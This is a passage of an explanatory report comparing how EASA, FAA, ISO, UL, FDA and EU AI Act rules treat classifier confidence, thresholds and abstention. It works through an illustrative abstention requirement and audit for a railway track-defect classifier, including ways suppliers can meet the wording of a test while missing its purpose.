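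NPA 2025-07, a Notice of Proposed Amendment from 10 November 2025, is the next step towards binding rules. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU AI Act. It still focuses on Levels 1 and 2, and still emphasises a defined operational domain, explainability and monitoring in service. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that organisations will have to "define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations, and maintain traceable records". An organisation could choose its abstention rate or selective error as an indicator, but EASA's explanation includes no confidence level that every system must reach.

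The proposal does include numbers for hazards. 120magl, a blog on drone regulation, reports in *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies* that "extremely improbable" means less than once in a billion operating hours. It also reports that the proposal excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that continue to learn in use. An hourly limit restricts how often harm may occur, and the applicant has to derive a threshold from it, much as the railway's limit of 50 missed defects was derived.

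The objectives in Issue 02 may change before the rules are final. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation by Waller, an EASA representative, shows that the agency kept some of its ethics objectives unchanged and moved over-reliance on AI to the human factors requirements. The objectives on confidence could change in similar ways.

Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses, and that a second proposal would apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, warned in the Halldale article that an AI system may stop giving answers at the limits of its operational design domain, or invent an answer without telling the user. Abstention prevents invented answers but can leave the pilot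 without an answer, so the pilot needs a fallback that works at that moment.

EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The new issue extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, systems that reason from explicit rules, and Level 3 systems, which can operate with no person present. EASA's document page still lists it as proposed, so Issue 02 remains the latest final version.

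mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal blog that summarises its opening chapters, describes the aim as "bounded and managed uncertainty", on the grounds that nobody can check every behaviour of a learned system. At Level 3, a remote person may step in only when the system raises an alert, or an independent oversight system may take that person's place. A confidently wrong answer is more dangerous under the first arrangement, because it would raise no alert based on low confidence, and nobody would be watching.

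The new issue would also allow an AI system's required assurance level to drop by one if the system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. The track classifier might qualify if it found many defects that inspectors miss, but the railway would still have to count the defects that the classifier missed and inspectors would have found.

### The industry standard that is still a draft

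EASA expects industry standards to supply some of the missing methods. The most relevant is ED-324, which EUROCAE, the European organisation for civil aviation equipment standards, is developing with SAE International, an engineering standards body. SAE will publish it as ARP6983. As of 5 December 2026, EUROCAE's page for the responsible working group, WG-114, lists ED-324 as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December.

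The date has already slipped from June 2026, the target that SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) presented in August 2025. That month, EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September. Documents with supporting information and worked use cases are planned for June 2027, so early users of the standard may have to work without them.

Even after publication, ED-324 will bind an applicant only if a regulator adopts it or a contract requires it. An applicant who wants to use the draft now should get the authority's agreement first and should not cite any threshold in it as settled.

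### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started from individual applications instead of general objectives. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety proposes to work within existing certification rules and to develop new methods only where those rules clearly fall short. When a project raises a new question, the FAA and the applicant settle it in an issue paper, which records the agreed means of compliance.

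Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins Aerospace, describe how Collins used this process for a neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. Collins deliberately chose a function of low criticality, since the network only advises the pilot, who makes the decision. The company gave the FAA descriptions of the network, its operational design domain and its training, along with test results on its accuracy and reliability. The FAA then approved an issue paper with a means of compliance for the network.

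That list of evidence includes neither a confidence score nor a rule for abstention. This seems reasonable for this function, since a poor recommendation might waste fuel but a pilot can ignore it. The FAA could ask for both for a network that reads runway signs. The five questions therefore have no general answer in the United States, and an applicant has to settle them with the FAA for each project.

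This approach lets both sides fit the evidence to the risk without waiting for a standard. But an agreement about altitude advice gives little guidance to the next applicant, whose system may be very different. The FAA's roadmap anticipates this by starting with low-risk functions and relying on industry standards as experience grows. It also distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which change in use, and limits initial approvals to learned systems. That limit would at least mean the railway was using the same classifier it had tested.

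*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems (2026)*, a US research report, evaluates current verification methods and describes remaining uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. The report sets no requirements, though its findings may influence later guidance.

### Road vehicles

Carmakers have two main documents on the safety of AI, and neither is law. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and extends the existing standards on electronic faults and on hazards that arise when a system works as designed but not well enough. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster than a full international standard.

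Under ISO/PAS 8800, the manufacturer derives safety requirements for the AI component from those for the vehicle, then collects evidence that the component meets them. Salay and colleagues found that many safety cases lack this link. The design can include a confidence score and a threshold, but the manufacturer has to decide whether the hazard makes them necessary and set the values to suit the car's fallback.

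UL 4600 is a voluntary US standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars. It first appeared in 2020, and its third edition came out in 2023. The manufacturer writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe, and an independent assessor reviews it. The standard contains long lists of things to consider but sets no minimum level of performance. Under the standard, the manufacturer also defines safety performance indicators and monitors them once the product is in use.

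For a classifier, one such indicator might be the share of confident answers that turn out to be wrong. If a manufacturer's argument relies on the classifier abstaining when it is unsure, the assessor can ask for evidence that it does so. UL 4600 does not require the classifier to abstain if the argument relies on something else, such as a separate radar that stops the car.

Law or contracts can give such documents more force. A regulator might require a safety case, or a buyer might make compliance with UL 4600 a condition of purchase. Compliance with either document does not by itself give a vehicle legal permission to drive.

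### General functional safety

ISO/IEC TR 5469, from January 2024, covers AI in safety functions in any industry. As a technical report, it gives advice but sets no requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes by how far engineers can apply existing functional safety standards to it. For technology that those standards do not fully cover, it discusses extra measures, including a conventionally engineered function that supervises the AI and can take over.

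A supervisor of that kind could use a confidence score or check the output against physical limits. The report lets the engineer choose the method and set any threshold. ISO and IEC have begun work on a successor, the TS 22440 series, with one part for requirements and others for guidance and examples. A technical specification can contain requirements, so it could turn some of this advice into pass-or-fail tests for assessors to apply. A company would still not have to follow it unless a law, a regulator or a contract required it to.

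### Medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices in the United States, has no general rule that a classifier must show its confidence or abstain. Its guidance contains recommendations, and a manufacturer can propose another way to meet the law. The broadest guidance on AI in devices, published as a draft in January 2025, recommends that manufacturers explain what the device outputs, who will use it and how well it performs, including in different groups of patients. It also recommends reporting performance estimates with confidence intervals.

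In separate guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA allows a manufacturer to describe certain future changes to an AI device in advance. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. A plan might cover retraining or a limited threshold adjustment, along with the tests required before the change is made. For a classifier that abstains, the plan should include tests of both wrong answers and abstentions.

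IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018, examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. It reports that it has found more than mild disease, that it has not, or that the images are too poor to analyse, in which case staff can photograph the eyes again. The device abstains based on a check of the input images, and it does not show the clinician a score for each diagnosis.

Abràmoff and colleagues published the trial behind the authorisation in 2018. Human experts could establish the condition of 852 participants. The device returned a result for 819 of them (96.1%) and abstained on the other 33. Among the 819, it detected 87.2% of those with disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. The targets set in the trial plan were 85% and 82.5%, respectively.

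The targets were set for that device and its intended use, and a different screening test could need different ones. The evidence was also weaker than the comparison with the targets suggests, because the 95% confidence interval for detection went down to 81.8%. The trial therefore did not establish at that confidence level that the true rate was above 85%. A railway that judged its classifier by the upper bound on its error, as described earlier, would not accept such a result as proof that the target had been met.

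### Articles 13 to 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, a binding law, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Articles 13 to 15 set requirements for high-risk AI systems, which include certain products and certain uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring.

Under Article 13, the provider must give users the information they need to interpret the system's output, including the system's expected accuracy and what could affect it. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who are able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override an output, and stop the system safely. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness, and the instructions for use must state the accuracy and how the provider measured it.

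These articles do not expressly require a classifier to give a confidence score for each answer, apply a threshold or abstain. Article 14 gives a person the power to reject an answer, which is different from a classifier withholding it. Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, so a provider could present abstention with a fallback as one way to comply.

*The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI* (2024) argues that confidence estimates could help providers comply. Under Article 14, they could help users judge how reliable an output is. The technical documentation has to describe measures for interpreting outputs, and confidence estimates could be one of them. Providers could also use logged low-confidence answers to improve the next version. The argument does not establish that confidence scores are mandatory. It concerns general-purpose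 models but applies at least as well to a classifier with a fixed set of classes.

Article 15 requires providers to declare a classifier's accuracy but does not specify how to count abstentions. The track classifier's accuracy can be anything from 89.4% to 99.4%, depending on how the railway counts them. A careful provider would state the selective error and the abstention rate together. Article 13 supports this, because a user cannot properly interpret one without the other.

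The Act adopted in 2024 set these requirements to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission (2025) then proposed an amendment as part of a wider programme to simplify EU rules. It would delay the requirements until supporting standards were ready, but no later than 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. Providers can find the date that applies to their system in the current consolidated text of the Act.

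The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting standards that would add detail to the articles. One draft, prEN 18229, has a part on logging, transparency and human oversight and another on accuracy and robustness. A system that follows a standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, but only once the standard is finished and the Commission has accepted it and published a reference to it.

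Aircraft, cars and railway equipment come under a separate part of the Act. The EU must take the requirements of Articles 13 to 15 into account when it writes the rules for each sector, but those articles do not apply directly. EASA (2026) cites Article 108 for this requirement in aviation, which explains why EASA is writing its own specifications. The track classifier would probably fall under sector rules too if it formed part of regulated railway equipment.

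### The frameworks compared

The answers below describe general requirements. An authority can still ask for more in a particular project.

| Framework | Confidence indication | Threshold | Abstention | Who sets the number | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Yes, EXP-04 | Implied by EXP-07 | Not required | Applicant | Guidance; Issue 03 is still a proposal |
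| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Not final | Not final | Not final | Organisation defines its performance indicators | Proposal |
| EUROCAE ED-324 / SAE ARP6983 | Not final | Not final | Not final | Not final | Draft |
| FAA | Depends on the project | Depends on the project | Depends on the project | Applicant, with FAA agreement | Existing rules and issue papers |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | If the safety requirements call for it | Same | Same | Manufacturer | Published specification, voluntary |
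| UL 4600 | If the safety case relies on it | Same | Same | Manufacturer, reviewed by an assessor | Published standard, voluntary |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Optional | Optional | Optional | Engineer | Published report, advice only |
| FDA | Depends on the device | Depends on the device | Depends on the device | Manufacturer, reviewed by the FDA | Binding device law, non-binding AI guidance |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13–15 | Not expressly required | Not required | Not required | Provider declares accuracy | Binding law with delayed application |

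### Why regulators leave the numbers to applicants

The main reason regulators give is proportionality. EASA argues that assurance effort should match both the risk and how far people rely on the system. A tool needs qualification when people act on its outputs unchecked, but the same tool may need none if someone independently checks every output. A classifier that suggests which photographs to look at first can therefore have a much lower threshold than one that clears a line for traffic, even if both use the same network.

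Regulators also want rules that can outlast the current technology. In the Halldale article, the regulatory affairs team of CAE, a training company, describes EASA's proposal as high-level requirements that do not depend on any particular technology. The FAA prefers to learn from real projects first and to rely on industry standards, which can change faster than regulations. A number written into law in 2020 might have suited that year's networks but not later ones, because newer image models tend to be underconfident where older ones were overconfident.

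Test results also support leaving the choice open. In Khokhar and colleagues' tests on network traffic, a threshold of 0.8 withheld most of one classifier's answers and almost none of another's. A law that required a score of 0.8 would have made the first classifier nearly useless and done almost nothing to reduce the second's errors. It would also encourage suppliers to raise their classifiers' scores, which is much easier than making better classifiers.

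Applicants may choose a number their system already meets, and EASA relies on oversight to address this. Its questions for other aviation authorities include what evidence, access and expertise an authority needs to judge an application, and whether the expected human role is realistic. Oversight works only if the authority has staff who can recognise a weak test of a confidence score. An authority without such staff might find a fixed number easier to enforce, even though it would be a poor measure of safety.

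Regulators are more willing to set numerical limits on harm than on confidence, because a fatal accident is equally bad whichever network caused it. Railway and aviation standards both limit dangerous failures per hour. An authority can therefore hold every supplier to the same limit on missed defects and still let each one choose its own confidence threshold, as long as the supplier has to show how it derived its threshold from that limit.

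## Writing and auditing an abstention requirement

None of the official rules gives numbers for the track classifier, so the railway and its assessor have to write their own requirement. The requirement below is an illustration. No authority has adopted it, and another railway would need different figures.

| Clause | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1. Domain | The classifier answers only on images within the ranges of its domain table. The assessor draws the test images at random from stretches of line that the supplier has not used, and no piece of rail appears twice. |
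| 2. Missed defects | The classifier and the inspectors who review its withheld images together pass no more than 1% of dangerous defects as sound. |
| 3. Wrong answers | No more than 1% of the classifier's answers are wrong. |
| 4. Abstentions | The classifier abstains on no more than 13% of images. |
| 5. Calibration near the threshold | Among answers scored 0.80–0.90, and among those scored 0.90–0.95, the mean score exceeds the share of right answers by no more than 0.05. |
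| 6. Groups | On wet rail and on dry rail, taken separately, no more than 2% of answers are wrong. |
| 7. Time for the fallback | An inspector judges each withheld image within 24 hours. If this takes longer, trains slow down over that rail until somebody has judged it. |
| 8. Alarms | The railway audits 1,000 random answers a month. If it finds 13 or more errors, or if the second inspection finds nine or more missed defects in a month, it treats the affected answers as abstentions until it knows the cause. |
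| 9. Changes | After any change to the classifier, score, threshold or camera, the assessor repeats the tests on fresh images and allows for all earlier tests when setting the pass mark. |

The test has to show, with 95% statistical assurance, that the classifier meets the limits in clauses 2 to 6. The assessor doesn't need to correct for testing several limits, because the classifier has to meet all of them.

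### Reasons for the clauses

The percentages in the later clauses depend on how the assessor draws the sample. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025), a white paper on the certification scheme of the inspection company TÜV Austria, gives the example of a factory where 80% of the parts are blue and 20% are red. A program that judged every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly would be 80% accurate on a random sample but 50% accurate on a sample with equal numbers of each colour.

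Clause 2 uses the 1% limit from the hazard analysis, which also counts the defects that inspectors miss. Clause 3 mainly limits false alarms and confusion between types of defect, which waste the crews' time. The 13% in clause 4 comes from staffing. An inspector who works three hours a day at 30 seconds an image can review 360 images a day, or about 131,000 a year.

Clause 5 covers only scores near 0.9 because a small change in the threshold would affect images with those scores first. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, argue that expected calibration error often can't be estimated from data, and propose a measure that can be, based on intervals of scores. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) lists that measure as suited to decision rules that change in only one direction as the score rises,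 and a single threshold is such a rule. The clause limits only overconfidence because underconfidence adds reviews, which clause 4 already limits.

The group limits in clause 6 protect the railway when the weather changes. At present, the overall error exceeds 1% once 21% of images show wet rail. If the error on wet rail were 2%, the overall error would not exceed 1% until about 42% of images showed wet rail.

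False-positive rates can differ widely between groups at the same setting. Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025) tested the face-matching software that police use to search custody photographs. At a lower setting, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the false-positive rate was 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. The rate for Black women was 9.9%.

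The 24-hour period in clause 7 is based on the assumption that a crack is unlikely to become dangerous within a day. Track engineers would have to confirm this. Clause 8 repeats the alarm limits calculated earlier for the monthly audit and the second inspection.

Clause 9 is necessary because, as Schweighofer and colleagues explain, test results hold only for the version tested. They describe two ways to keep the total chance of approving a bad version at 5% over repeated tests. One is fixed-sequence testing, in which no version can pass after an earlier one has failed. The other divides the 5% among the versions in advance. Suppose the first version gets 2.5% and the second 1.25%. If the first passes, its share carries over and the assessor tests the second at 3.75%, but if it fails, the second is tested at only 1.25%. Under this split, the railway would need 97.5% assurance for the first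 version, but a failure would not end the project.

### Judging the track classifier

Suppose the assessor drew the 10,000 test images as clause 1 requires. The results at a threshold of 0.9 are:

| Clause | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Domain | 10% of images show wet rail, as the domain table expects | Passes |
| 2. Missed defects | About 50 defects, and no test of the inspectors | Undecided |
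| 3. Wrong answers | 60 of 9,000; the most allowed is 74 | Passes |
| 4. Abstentions | 1,000 of 10,000; upper bound 10.5% | Passes |
| 5. Calibration | Gap of 0.117 for scores of 0.80–0.90, and 0.020 for 0.90–0.95 | Fails |
| 6. Groups | Wet rail: 30 of 800; the most allowed is 9 | Fails |
| 7. Time for the fallback | One inspector for three hours a day | Passes only with speed limits |
| 8. Alarms | No record from service | Undecided |
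| 9. Changes | First version | Does not yet apply |

The assessor should refuse approval for now, but the two failures differ in importance. The clause 5 failure does not currently cause the classifier to release errors, because it withholds every answer scored below 0.9. The failure would matter if somebody relied on the scores to lower the threshold or showed them to inspectors. A railway could drop clause 5 more easily than any other clause, as long as the railway measures errors directly. The supplier can probably repair the score with isotonic regression, then set a new threshold and repeat the tests.

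The failure on wet rail is more serious. Having the classifier abstain on all wet rail would reduce the selective error to 0.37%, but it would also raise the abstention rate to 18%, so the classifier would fail clause 4 instead. The classifier needs to become more accurate on wet rail, probably through training on more images of it.

Testing clause 2 takes about 1,940 known defects, of which the classifier and inspectors together may miss at most 12. If the classifier abstains on 60% of them, the inspectors would judge about 1,160. Showing the inspectors only defects would make the test too easy, because they would soon expect a defect in every image. The railway could instead add ten of these defects a day to the normal queue, which would take about four months.

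On clause 7, the inspector would need about a week to clear the backlog from one foggy night. With 20 such nights spread over the year, some trains would run slowly on about 140 days. The railway might prefer to pay for more inspectors on those days.

### One required score for every classifier

A certifier could avoid most of this work by requiring the same minimum score, such as 0.95, for every answer from every system. An inspector could check compliance by reading one setting, and buyers could compare products by how many inputs each one answers.

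Police use of live face matching gives this idea some support. The software compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score. Computer Weekly reports that NPL tested NEC's Neoface V4 and found that two forces could get equitable results across gender and ethnicity with a threshold of 0.6. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were true matches at that threshold. A fixed threshold can evidently work for one type of program in one use, if somebody has tested it there.

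The same figures show why the 0.6 threshold does not transfer to other programs. Only 0.5% of the alerts were wrong, though someone who read 0.6 as a probability would expect up to 40%. Even with the same program, the false match rate at 0.6 depends on the size of the watchlist. NPL found one false match per 6,000 people with a watchlist of 10,000 faces, and one per 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000.

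A supplier can also meet a required score by inflating the classifier's scores. With the track classifier's original scores, a required score of 0.95 admits 8,500 images, with 15 wrong answers. If the supplier halves the distance between each score and 1, 0.9 becomes 0.95, and the same requirement admits the 9,000 images that originally scored at least 0.9, with 60 wrong answers. If the supplier divides the distance by 12, 0.4 becomes 0.95. No test image scored below 0.4, so the classifier answers all 10,000 and gets 500 wrong.

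Requiring calibration as well would rule out this stretching, but not the constant score of 0.95, which is also calibrated and would let every error through. Even with a score that ranks well, 0.95 would be the wrong threshold for most systems. By Chow's rule, it is the best choice only where a wrong answer is 20 times as bad as an abstention. It may be far too lenient for detecting cracks and too strict for sorting holiday photographs.

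Certifiers can compare products without fixing a score. For example, they could ask every supplier of track classifiers what abstention rate is needed to prove a selective error below 1% on the same test images. The track classifier needs a rate of about 10%, and stretching its scores cannot change that figure.

### Limits on error and rules about development

A certifier can also set rules for how the supplier develops the classifier. The Swiss scheme certAInty relies heavily on such rules. Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW) and the certification company CertX developed it between November 2022 and December 2024, according to ZHAW's *certAInty* project page. ZHAW reports that CertX now bases its assessment services on the scheme.

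*AI Assessment in Practice*, by Forster, Schilling and colleagues, describes a certification scheme that draws on 38 standards, laws and guidelines. The scheme has 139 objectives with 260 means of compliance, which are processes, documents and technical methods. Human oversight accounts for 62 of the objectives, reliability for 36 and safety for two. The applicant assesses the system's risk, and the certifier checks that assessment. The applicant also chooses and justifies the performance measures and states the expected performance. Fairness and data privacy have yet to be added.

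Two trials by the Swiss team show what can go wrong when the applicant sets the target. In *Certification Scheme For Artificial Intelligence Based Systems*, Billeter, Brunner and colleagues applied the scheme to a program that finds vehicles on construction sites. They set what they call an arbitrary goal of more than 90% precision (the share of reported vehicles that are correct), averaged over seven types of vehicle. They trained the program until it met the goal on validation images, but on the test images the average was about 87%.

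The goal also placed no limit on missed vehicles. The program found 97% of bulldozers but only 59% of mobile cranes, which made up 3% of the vehicles in the data. A railway with a similar goal could approve a classifier that missed a rare type of crack.

In the other trial, Denzel, Brunner and colleagues assessed a program that classifies photographs of skin lesions (*Towards the Certification of AI-based Systems*). They added noise and changed the brightness to imitate real cameras. Accuracy fell from 71% with mild noise alone to 68% with the strongest combination of noise and brightness change, while expected calibration error rose from 0.10 to 0.21. The trial set no limit on calibration error, so the assessors could report the increase but had no basis for failing the program.

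TÜV Austria's scheme gives more weight to measured performance. Its domain definition has three parts: the intended use and operating conditions, the technical requirements for the inputs, and a sampling method that another party can repeat. The developer derives minimum performance requirements from the purpose, the law and a risk analysis. A statistical test on independently drawn samples must then show that the system exceeds these minimums.

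Schweighofer and colleagues illustrate the test with a required accuracy of 90%. A classifier with a measured accuracy of 94% fails if it was tested on 100 samples (p = 0.12) but passes if it was tested on 200 (p = 0.03).

The scheme also partly covers abstention. The auditors examine whether the applicant's measure of uncertainty suits the data, how the applicant tested it and what the system does when uncertainty is high. The white paper sets no universal score. According to its *Trusted AI* page, TÜV AUSTRIA certifies only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, so the track classifier would qualify. The scheme described in the white paper was not accredited, and its certificate did not replace the official assessment under the EU AI Act.

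Suppliers can't meet limits on measured error with paperwork alone, and they remain free to choose the technology. But these limits depend on a valid test. Schweighofer and colleagues call it "an illusion to assume that performance tests alone are sufficient", and also examine how the developer collected the data, trained the model and plans to monitor it. Rules about development are also useful where failures are too rare to test, but a supplier can follow every step and still produce a poor classifier.

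The best combination for the railway is to pass or fail the classifier on the error limits and to use process rules mainly to protect the tests, as the rules on drawing samples and retesting in clauses 1 and 9 do.

### What auditors have found

Many of the faults TÜV Austria found in its audits concerned the data. Some developers had split frames from one video between training and testing, so the test images were nearly copies of training images. One system was meant for all of Europe, but its developers had trained and tested it only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Other developers had imitated difficult operating conditions with image filters and never tested their systems in real ones.

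Schweighofer and colleagues also describe a published example of leakage between training and test data. Researchers trained a program to detect pneumonia using 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. They first split the X-rays at random, so images from the same patients ended up in both the training and test sets, and the program learned to recognise features of individual patients. Performance fell when the researchers later kept all of each patient's images in the same set.

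Auditors found other problems that bear directly on abstention. Some developers used visual explanations of a model's answer to judge how far to trust it, when they should have estimated its uncertainty. Some kept no log of when the fallback took over, and some never tested their input checks separately from the rest of the system. The auditors also found test sets that were too small and developers who ignored systematic errors because the overall result looked good enough.

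Missing documentation can prevent auditors from approving a system. In *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) tried to assess an emotion-recognition program from an art installation. They used a public catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, partly because TÜV Austria's full catalogue was not public. They examined reliability and fairness, and could approve neither. The program lacked complete documentation and robustness tests, and nobody had defined how to measure its fairness. Its development team had disbanded, so the assessors had to assume which version of the model the installation used.

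### Meeting the wording and missing the purpose

A supplier can satisfy the wording of a requirement without making the railway safer, sometimes by accident.

| Method | Effect on the track classifier | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the threshold after seeing the test results | A threshold picked to show just under 1% wrong answers exceeds 1% on new images about half the time | Compare the threshold with a dated record made before the draw, and test it on fresh images |
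| Leaving withheld images out of the report | "Accuracy" rises from 95% to 99.3% | Check that answered and withheld images add up to the number drawn |
| Testing on easy images | On dry rail alone, the selective error is 0.37% | Compare the test conditions with records from trains in service |
| Testing on near-copies of training images | The measured error falls, but the error in use does not | Compare places and dates, and test on a line new to the supplier |
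| Merging groups | Wet and dry rail together show 0.67%, which hides 3.75% on wet rail | Fix the groups before the draw |
| Withholding most defects | The classifier misses fewer defects, but tired inspectors may miss more | Count the inspectors' misses too |
| Lowering the threshold after approval | Going from 0.9 to 0.8 releases 80 more wrong answers per 10,000 images | Compare the setting in the running software with the approved one |

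To prevent several of these problems, the assessor should have the supplier commit to its choices early. Priye and colleagues list four things that have to be settled before anyone draws the certification sample: how the classifier calculates its score, how cases fall into groups, the order in which the assessor will try the thresholds, and the conditions the sample represents.

Users as well as suppliers can press for a lower threshold. Police leaders learned in September 2024 that the software for searching custody photographs was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. DESIblitz reports that the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher confidence threshold. According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, forces complained that they were getting fewer potential suspects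 and got the order overturned. A railway short of inspectors would have a similar motive to lower its threshold, so clause 9 requires new tests after such a change.

Mistakes in the software that produces the report can have the same effect as deliberate gaming. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) lists errors that an audit found in an earlier draft. The researchers had chosen a setting by its observed error and then certified it on the upper bound, a procedure that does not control the error. A template printed a sentence about a "safety guarantee" that the program's log contradicted. A script for "external validation" had scored no external data, and three of the four figures contained values that matched no stored result. The researchers corrected these errors, but a later audit found another in a table.

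An assessor who read only the finished report could easily have missed most of these. For the track classifier, the assessor should therefore obtain a record of each test image's place, date, score, answer (even if withheld) and true class, and recalculate every figure from those records.
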